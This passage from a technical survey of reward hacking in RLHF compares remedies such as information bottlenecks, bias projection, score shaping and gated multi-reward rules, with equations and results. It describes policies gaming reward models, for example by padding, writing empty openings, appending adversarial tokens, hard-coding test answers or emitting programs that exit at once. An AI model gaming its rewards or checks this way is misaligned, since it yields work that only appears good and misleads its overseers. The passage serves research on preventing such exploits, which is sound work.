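The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,065 pairs of human-written or human-ranked conversations. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs only fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on the 66% of held-out pairs where people had preferred the longer response, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on the rest.

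These figures imply that the quality head still scores the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. It therefore favors longer responses more often than people did, even though its scores have almost no correlation with length. One likely reason is that the added term measures correlation separately among the chosen responses in a batch and among the rejected ones, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. A policy, however, earns reward by changing its answer to the same prompt.

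*ODIN* includes policy optimization with PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' responses with the starting policy's, and the researchers plotted the results against average length. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality head beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model's policies had more extensive tuning, which included length penalties and clipped rewards. Eight students also preferred answers from the policies trained on the quality head at matched lengths. The design therefore gave better answers for a given length, but the experiment covers only length bias and, without a gold reward, can't show whether overoptimization set in later.

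### An information bottleneck

A developer who doesn't know which features are spurious can't give them a head of their own. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, instead make the reward model compress each response into a short code and compute the score from the code. Let $X$ be the text, $S$ the code and $Y$ the preference label. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The ideal code maximizes

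$$I(S;Y)-\lambda\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $I(S;Y)$ is what the code reveals about the preference, $I(X;S\mid Y)$ is whatever else it reveals about the text, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that extra information.

Neither quantity is computable for real text, so the method replaces them with bounds. Since the network computes $S$ from $X$ alone, $I(X;S)=I(S;Y)+I(X;S\mid Y)$, which means that $I(X;S\mid Y)$ is at most $I(X;S)$. That in turn is the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for one text and its distribution over all texts. Replacing the latter with a standard normal distribution can only increase the average, so

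$$I(X;S\mid Y)\;\le\; I(X;S)\;\le\;\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

For the preference term, any predictor $q$ of the label from the code gives a lower bound:

$$I(S;Y)\;\ge\; H(Y)+\mathbb E\big[\log q(Y\mid S)\big].$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is a constant. If $q$ is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to scores $g(s)$, the rest is the usual loss with its sign reversed. For one preference pair, training therefore minimizes

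$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big)+\lambda\sum_{i\in\{c,r\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x_i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The network outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $d_j$ for each entry of the code, then adds noise of that size. Each entry adds $\tfrac12(m_j^2+d_j^2-1-\log d_j^2)$ to the KL divergence. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and adds nothing. Suppose another entry has mean 2 for responses with an apology and −2 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It adds 2.3 to the KL divergence per response, which becomes 0.46 in the loss per pair at $\lambda=0.1$, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues. A noisier entry would add less. Guessing at random gives a preference loss of 0.69, so an entry as precise as this one has to reduce that loss a lot to be worth keeping.

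Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a filter that removes information irrelevant to human preferences, but the objective only penalizes information that doesn't help predict the labels, and spurious features do help. Length alone would predict 66% of the labels in the test set used for *ODIN*. The bottleneck might drop such a cue because it improves prediction too little for the information it takes to encode, but it might also keep the cue and drop something subtler that takes more information to encode. Their bound on generalization error doesn't settle which will happen, because it concerns average error on the training distribution, and low average error doesn't guarantee low regret.

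### What happened under optimization

The results are better than this argument suggests. Miao and colleagues trained proxies with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, with and without flipping a quarter of the labels. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy reward rose, especially with flipped labels. With the bottleneck, both rewards kept rising until the end of training.

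Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary proxy helped up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger penalties reduced the gold reward too much, and no setting matched the bottleneck. The ordinary proxy also deteriorated badly when the policy trained on a different set of prompts, while the bottleneck proxy held up fairly well.

They repeated the comparison with 7-billion-parameter models and human preference data, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the bottleneck policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

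| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |

The policy also wrote shorter responses than with the ordinary reward model on every dataset checked, and it refused fewer harmless requests in the paper's examples. So the bottleneck weakened at least two familiar biases that nobody had named in advance. The paper did not test for others, such as sycophancy or unwarranted confidence.

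### Hacked responses as outliers

The code can also help detect overoptimization. Miao and colleagues plotted the codes of responses from before and after reinforcement learning, and the responses that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimized mostly lay far from the starting policy's responses. Their first index groups the trained policy's codes into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting policy, and sums these distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as the outliers appeared.

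In a 2025 extension, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace this index with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's codes. It resembles the factor in the earlier error bound for linear heads, which also grows in directions that the data barely cover. If the codes are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a known distribution, so one can flag any response whose distance would occur less than 1% of the time under the starting policy. For a code with 128 entries, a typical distance is about 11.3 and the threshold is about 13.0. The share of flagged responses then serves as a measure of hacking.

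A large distance shows that a response is unusual, but not necessarily that it is bad. GPT-4 checked for known symptoms, including excessive caution, ignoring the user's intent and repetitive text. The method would miss an exploit that looks ordinary in the bottleneck's code or depends on a feature the bottleneck has dropped. The pattern of outliers didn't appear in ordinary reward models, so a developer needs a bottleneck model to use the method, though that model can monitor a policy trained on a different reward model.

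The extension also uses the distance in training, where the policy maximizes $r(x,y)-\gamma D(s)$. This penalizes unusual codes rather than unusual wording, so the policy can vary its phrasing without being penalized. The table compares the bottleneck without this distance penalty against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, again as win and loss percentages.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
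|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 |

On harmlessness, the bottleneck alone did worse than the KL penalty for the two newer models. With the distance penalty added, it won on Qwen, 33.9% to 27.1%. Narrowing the features was therefore not enough to replace a limit on how far the policy can move.

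### Removing a bias after training

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, apply the projection from the hand-worked example to finished reward models. They tested five, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and one older model based on DeBERTa, and found several kinds of bias:

- **Length.** The older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.
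- **Confidence.** All five scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Position.** Scores depended on where an answer stood in a list of options.
- **Agreement with the user.** When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right.
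- **Familiar style.** Scores correlated weakly with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

To estimate a feature's direction, they average the hidden vectors of responses with the feature, subtract the average for matched responses without it, and scale the result to length 1. They then subtract the hidden vector's component along this direction, multiplied by an adjustable strength $\alpha$, from the hidden vector.

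At $\alpha=1$, this reduced the length and confidence biases and, in three models, the position bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections applied. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

The effect on useful signal is clearer when a response ends by stating low, medium or high confidence. A good reward model should favour high confidence only when the answer is right. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level each model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model, which was better calibrated at first, had been using those directions to track its actual uncertainty, so removing them did more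 harm than good.

With this method, Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Few directions, if any, would separate the two, since in both cases the response repeats what the user said. They expect a single projection to fail for familiar style too.

They tested the length correction with best-of-64 sampling (a KL divergence of about 3.2) but didn't train a policy. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They estimated a new direction for AlpacaEval from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a single estimate may not work for every kind of prompt.

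### Editing the head with good and hacked responses

*HARVE* edits the weights of the reward model's head and covers a wider range of exploits. Its 1,203 pairs of good and hacked responses fall into 13 categories. Attorneys drafted or revised the good responses in the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then wrote the hacked versions by introducing one flaw into each, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length almost unchanged. One 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the good response in only 21% of the pairs where the hacked one was missing its caveats.

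For each category where a reward model does badly, the method takes the training pairs in which the model scores the hacked response above the good one, and averages the differences between the two responses' hidden vectors. The score difference within a pair is $w^\top(h_{\text{hacked}}-h_{\text{good}})$, which is positive for all of these pairs. The average direction therefore has a positive product with $w$, so removing it must help on those pairs. Using only those pairs matters because the product was slightly negative on average across all training pairs.

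With several directions, the edit subtracts the part of $w$ that lies in the space they span:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,P\,w,$$

where $P$ projects onto that space. The part of the weights inside the space becomes $(1-\alpha)Pw$. The chosen strengths ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edited model penalizes those directions instead of ignoring them. At 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward.

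In the targeted categories, the edit raised how often the eight reward models preferred the good response by an average of 21.1 points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods did. The paper's text reports gains in the other categories for all eight models, but its results table shows losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them. On the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, average accuracy rose for seven models, although one model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the strengths, so it isn't an independent check.

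All of these results come from ranking fixed pairs, as *HARVE* acknowledges. Nobody optimized a policy against an edited model, or even used one to select among a policy's samples. A head that penalizes the flaws in a fixed set of hacked responses could still be exploited in other ways, including through features that look least like those flaws.

### Where the optimization pressure goes

Removing one bias from a reward model can make a remaining bias more harmful. Suppose a reward model adds up two spurious features, length and confidence, each with weight 1. Under the starting policy, both are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of −0.5, since longer answers contain more hedges. With a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, the optimal policy shifts the features' means by the covariance matrix times the weights, which is 0.5 for each. If an edit removes the weight on length, length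 shifts by −0.5 and confidence by 1.0, so the shift in confidence doubles even though its weight hasn't changed. If the correlation were +0.5, the same edit would reduce the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found something similar in a trained policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models, subtracting a penalty for each token. As the penalty increased from zero to its strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and they detected no change in sycophancy.

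The experiment used a length penalty rather than a projection or a discarded head, and it doesn't fully establish the mechanism. Dropping hedges shortens an answer, so a policy might do it regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. In either case, a developer who measured only length would have considered the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed dataset can rule this out, even one with access to the true reward. They construct four starting policies for which the same edit gives identical results on the dataset but leads to four different outcomes: a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution and an overcorrection. The two correlations above show why the starting policy matters. To tell the outcomes apart, one has to optimize a policy before and after the edit, then compare both the true reward and the other biases. They surveyed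 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to do this.

They also re-tested an earlier correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts on AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models then favoured short answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The projection did better, though it reduced the true reward for one of the five models.

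Edits usually change the scale of the scores as well. If they halve the scores, a policy trained with the same $\beta$ behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled, so apparent resistance to hacking may just be weaker optimization. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Letting the reward model see more

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach and give the reward model extra information, namely the policy's own hidden states. Their reasoning is that a frozen reward model goes wrong as the policy changes, and that these states show how it is changing. An attention layer uses the reward model's final hidden vector $H$ to pick out relevant parts of the policy's states and produces a second vector $\hat H$. The head then scores the mixture

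$$\omega_t H+(1-\omega_t)\hat H,$$

where $\omega_t$ starts at 1 and declines towards a set minimum during training. After each policy update, the attention layer and the head also train on new pairs, made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

Besides the AlpacaEval gains, the method raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the policy's states with random noise removed the benefit, and updating only an ordinary head gave a much smaller benefit. On held-out preference pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The policy moved further from its starting point than with an ordinary reward model and still received better ratings, so in these runs giving the reward model more information helped more than keeping the policy closer to its starting point would have.

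However, nobody compared gold rewards at equal KL divergence. The reward model also labels the new pairs without human judgement, so if it scores apologies too highly, the most apologetic response can become the preferred example in the next update.

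## Bounding the score and combining partial scores

A developer can also transform the reward model's scores before the policy learns from them, without changing the model itself. A function can flatten high scores so that extreme ones add little extra reward, or a rule can combine several scores, one for each step of a solution or each quality the developer wants. These functions and rules fit on one line, so the developer can often work out in advance what a policy would gain by exploiting them.

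### A sigmoid around a reference score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles: the reward should have fixed bounds, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples $M$ reference responses to the same prompt from the starting policy, scores them, and gives the policy

$$r_{\text{RL}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big).$$

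Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats one reference, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the only reference response scores 0. A response that also scores 0 gets a shaped reward of 0.5, one that scores 3 gets 0.953, and one that scores 10 gets 0.99995. The first 3 points add 0.45 to the reward, and the next 7 add less than 0.05. Shaping can therefore change which policy looks best. A policy that always scores 2 has a lower average raw score than one that scores 8 half the time and −2 otherwise, but a higher average shaped reward (0.88 against 0.56). With shaping, a policy gains more from improving bad responses than from raising good ones to extreme scores.

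Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and PAR's formula keeps that order for any one prompt, so an exploit with the highest raw score is still selected. A hard ceiling changes the result slightly, because all responses above it tie and the choice among them becomes arbitrary.

### What the experiments support

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts and measured how often the policy's responses beat the starting policy's, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Capping the raw score at a fixed value reduced reward hacking, and a lower cap worked better. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

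For the second principle, they compared several S-shaped functions. Those centred on the reference score gave higher win rates than uncentred ones, which may start the policy on a flat part of the curve. They also tried a function that saturates late, $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the score above the reference. Its slope at $x=0$ is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. Although both functions are bounded between 0 and 1, the policy trained with the late-saturating one improved slowly at first and later began to hack the reward.

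Another of their measurements may explain why. The reward model's preference for a response over the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8, or 1.4 points above the reference, and then became unreliable. The ordinary sigmoid gives 60% of the possible gain below that point, while the late-saturating function gives less than 1%.

The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after one pass over the training prompts. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against the starting policy.

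| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, for comparison | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Quality head from *ODIN* | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the scores. Training against the head that *ODIN* trains to ignore length produced the longest responses. Rescaling did almost as well as PAR in the first pass even though its reward does not level off, so that pass only weakly supports the second principle. In a second pass, rescaling's win rate declined while PAR's stayed high.

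As with edits that shrink the scores, part of PAR's advantage may come from weaker optimization. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, which is like making the KL penalty at least four times as strong. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also helps when training on the raw score.

Bounding the score rules out the heavy-tailed failure described earlier, but it leaves the policy plenty of room to exploit ordinary errors. The policy starts with an average reward of 0.5, because its responses and the references come from the same model, so it can gain at most 0.5. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 used in these experiments, a gain of that size can offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 100, far more than the 5.9 reached by best-of-1000 sampling.

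Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. Large rewards make its targets vary widely, and poor predictions lead to erratic updates. They prove that the variance of the discounted total reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1. With their discount factor of $\gamma=0.999$, this bound is one million, which is too loose to explain much about the actual runs. However, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR, which fits their explanation.

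Experiments with other models and algorithms also fit it. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, PPO with the raw score drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while PAR remained stable. Results for Llama3.1-8B were similar. PAR helped less with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. With GRPO, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 using the raw score and ended near 0.62 using PAR, while the proxy reward kept rising in both runs. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR, at 0.84 compared with 0.81.

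GRPO also undoes much of the shaping, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of two responses that score 6 and 10, the sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 4 points to 0.002, but GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

PAR did little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Its main benefit was keeping the policy near its best performance for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

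### Centring scores while the reward model trains

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, change the reward model's training instead. They write the score from a linear head as a product of two lengths and an angle:

$$r(x,y)=\|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\psi,$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector and $\psi$ is the angle between $h$ and $w$. In their experiments, $\|w\|$ stayed close to 1 throughout training. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as score gaps widen, so training widened them mostly by pushing the hidden vectors of chosen and rejected responses apart. The lengths of the hidden vectors became very uneven, which Hong and colleagues consider the main cause of poor generalization to new prompts and responses.

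Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds the squared average score of each training batch $B$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i})+r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

This term directly controls only the general level of the scores, which preference pairs leave undetermined, so it doesn't bound the score. For example, a pair with scores of 50 and −50 averages zero and incurs no penalty, while a pair with scores of 101 and 100 incurs a penalty of about 10,000 times $\lambda$. In practice, the term also made the lengths of the hidden vectors more even, on both familiar and unseen prompts and responses.

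Hong and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way gained more than 5% on difficult preference comparisons. A policy trained against it wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. A constant added to every score cancels, so centring alone can't explain the policy's improvement. The penalty must have changed how the reward model ranks responses or how far apart it scores them.

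### The cost of a flat reward

Flattening the score also slows learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how much the reward varies across the policy's likely responses. If these all get nearly the same reward, the policy's updates are tiny. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward, proxy or true, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$.

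A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be a poor training signal. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback prompts, with a separate reward model as the gold standard. They made one proxy by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order. The other proxies came from ordinary training on preference pairs, and the researchers normalized all rewards to the same scale.

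| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy with the highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Ordinary proxy with the lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did, because its reward was flat. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. A flat reward doesn't cause this slowdown in best-of-n, since a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal there.

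The same result explains why the policy learned so little at first with the late-saturating function. It also shows that an ordinary sigmoid slows learning once the policy has improved. If a policy's responses score either 1 point above or 1 point below the reference, the variance of the shaped reward is 0.053. If they later score 5 or 7 points above it, the variance falls to 0.000008, and the minimum time for a further fixed gain is about 19 times as long. This slowdown protects against exploits at high scores, but it affects genuine improvements there just as much.

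How flat a reward is depends on the policy too. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models differed from one starting policy to another. A function that levels off 3 points above a fixed score might separate a weak policy's responses well but give a strong policy's responses nearly equal scores. This is another reason to centre the function on the policy's starting responses.

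### Adding up steps or taking the worst

With a process reward model, the developer has to turn several step scores into one number. Suppose each step scores between 0 and 1.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong at the third step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus five easy steps | as above, then 0.95 five times | 8.25 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
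| One empty opening sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The sum ranks the wrong solution above the correct one because it has more steps, and padding increases its lead. The mean gets the unpadded comparison right, but five restatements of the problem are enough to reverse it. Padding doesn't change the minimum, because good steps can't make up for a bad one. However, the mean and the minimum both give their highest score to a response that doesn't attempt the problem, while the sum ranks it last.

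Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up rewards is the main reason why reinforcement learning with process reward models fails. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own and all later rewards. They replace this with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w,\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

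Steps up to the worst one share its low score, since they led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by replacing each step's reward with

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

and adding these up as usual. Low scores get most of the weight when $T$ is small. With their setting of $T=0.1$, the unpadded wrong solution in the table gets a total of 0.206, close to its minimum of 0.2. With $T=1$, it would get 0.62.

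They illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from training, which opens with three steps of general thinking and then makes errors. Their process reward model can give negative scores to wrong steps. With the sum, the first step received a credit of 2.54 and the first wrong step received −1.07, so training would make general thinking more likely and attempts at a solution less likely. With the minimum (at $T=1$), the same two steps received −0.14 and −0.32.

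Training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems collapsed at step 25 when they used the sum. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on whether the final answer was correct. The sum also produced much larger credits, so larger updates may explain part of the early collapse.

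The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't stop it. Around training step 270, the process reward rose sharply as the share of correct answers fell. Every run that used only process rewards had this problem. The policy had learned to write irrelevant text such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without using the steps that follow, so a harmless remark gets a high score even if no solution comes after it.

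The policy also exploited the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. When Cheng and colleagues computed the baseline per step, more was subtracted in total from responses with more steps, and the policy began to write its whole response as one very long step. Computing the baseline per token fixed this.

The most effective fix was to check final answers on a tenth of the problems. Training then remained stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the mixed reward led by only about 0.6 points. The gains were more evenly spread for the two other base models.

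Answer checking can fail too. In a run with doubled process rewards, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving no reward to responses flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### High process scores without correct answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of process reward model under stronger optimization. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, so the reward is the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the reward is the lowest step score. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only these rewards.

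With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". For the same reason, an empty opening gets the top score in the table above when partial scores are combined by taking their minimum.

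Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style by rewording the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rewording, but so few of the answers were correct that sound reasoning can hardly explain it either.

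The policy was weak for such hard problems, so its low accuracy doesn't show that the reward destroyed an existing ability. Like the small model that copied reference kernels, it had almost no way to earn a reward without hacking. A policy that already solved some of the problems might have started hacking later, as happened in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues.

A second test searched directly for tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. Adding 100 optimized tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same tokens raised scores on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The Qwen model's score didn't rise. A minimum should resist this attack, because the wrong step is still there after the tokens have been added. A policy in training can avoid the wrong step by leaving out the solution. Resistance to added text therefore says little about resistance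 to reinforcement learning. (The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum, since the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model also resisted fairly well without it.)

### When one criterion is easier than another

Developers often reward several qualities at once, such as correctness and brevity. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show that combining two sensible rewards can ruin performance on the one that matters most. They call a rule for combining rewards symmetric if swapping the rewards leaves the total unchanged, as with a plain average.

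Their model has a primary criterion that is hard to satisfy, an auxiliary one that is easy, and a policy that can pursue either. A fraction $\eta$ of responses satisfies both, whichever the policy pursues. Of the remaining responses, those that pursue the auxiliary criterion always meet it, and those that pursue the primary one meet it with probability $\rho$. For a symmetric rule $f$, the expected advantage of pursuing the easy criterion is

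$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big].$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and the rule pays for meeting a single criterion.

With $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and a plain average, pursuing the easy criterion earns 0.55 and pursuing the hard one earns 0.505. If the true reward puts a weight of 0.9 on the hard criterion, which is the primary one, and 0.1 on the easy one, pursuing the easy criterion earns 0.19 and pursuing the hard one earns 0.83. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's expected updates lead the policy to the easy criterion from any starting point. The true reward first rises, as the policy stops producing responses that satisfy neither criterion, and then falls. Their model leaves out strategies that aim for both criteria at once, so it can't show how readily a real policy would find one.

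The experiments tested two auxiliary rewards on mathematics problems. One favored responses under 200 tokens. The other was deliberately flawed and favored negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the rewards that several rules give and the share of new problems that Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters solved at least once in four attempts.

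| Rule | Auxiliary only | Correct only | Both | Solved, with brevity reward | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 48.1% / 63.4% | 48.1% / 63.4% |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 13.8% / 22.0% | 2.6% / 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 20.2% / 21.3% | 4.0% / 61.6% |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14.2% / 21.9% | 38.7% / 5.1% |
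| Gated by correctness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 45.3% / 58.1% | 49.4% / 63.2% |

With the plain average, a reward for brevity shrank responses to about nine tokens containing a guessed answer. The reward for negative answers made almost every answer negative. On programming tasks, a reward for running time under 3 milliseconds led to programs that exited at once, and the smaller model no longer solved any of the problems.

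Unequal weights block the exploit only if the policy sometimes gets the hard part right. If no response in a group is correct and one is short, the short one stands out just as much with a weight of 0.1 as with 0.5, for the same reason that a smaller reward for copied kernels wouldn't have helped. The smaller model eventually gave almost entirely negative answers at every weight in that range, and lower weights only delayed this. Standardizing each criterion's scores separately before adding them also failed.

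The minimum gives no reward for meeting the auxiliary criterion alone, yet it still led to guessing. It also gives no partial credit for a correct solution of 300 tokens, while a short guess is occasionally right and then earns full reward. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the minimum did worse than the gated rule even at the goal it rewards, producing short correct answers 20.5% of the time compared with 33.2%.

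### Gates and their weak points

Li and colleagues call the gated rule trust-anchored gating. One criterion serves as the anchor, and the others count only if a response satisfies it:

$$f=R_{\text{anchor}}\cdot\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_kR_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

Gating provably leads the policy to the primary criterion from any starting point in the two-criterion model, as long as $\lambda$ is positive and the policy has some chance of success. In the brevity experiments, gating shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one, compared with training on correctness alone, but it lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 5 points.

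The gate makes the whole score depend on the anchor. A program that passes the visible tests by hard-coding their answers will probably also be short and fast. The gated rule then gives it 1, while a slow program that actually solves the problem gets 0.5. Scoring correctness alone would give both programs the same reward.

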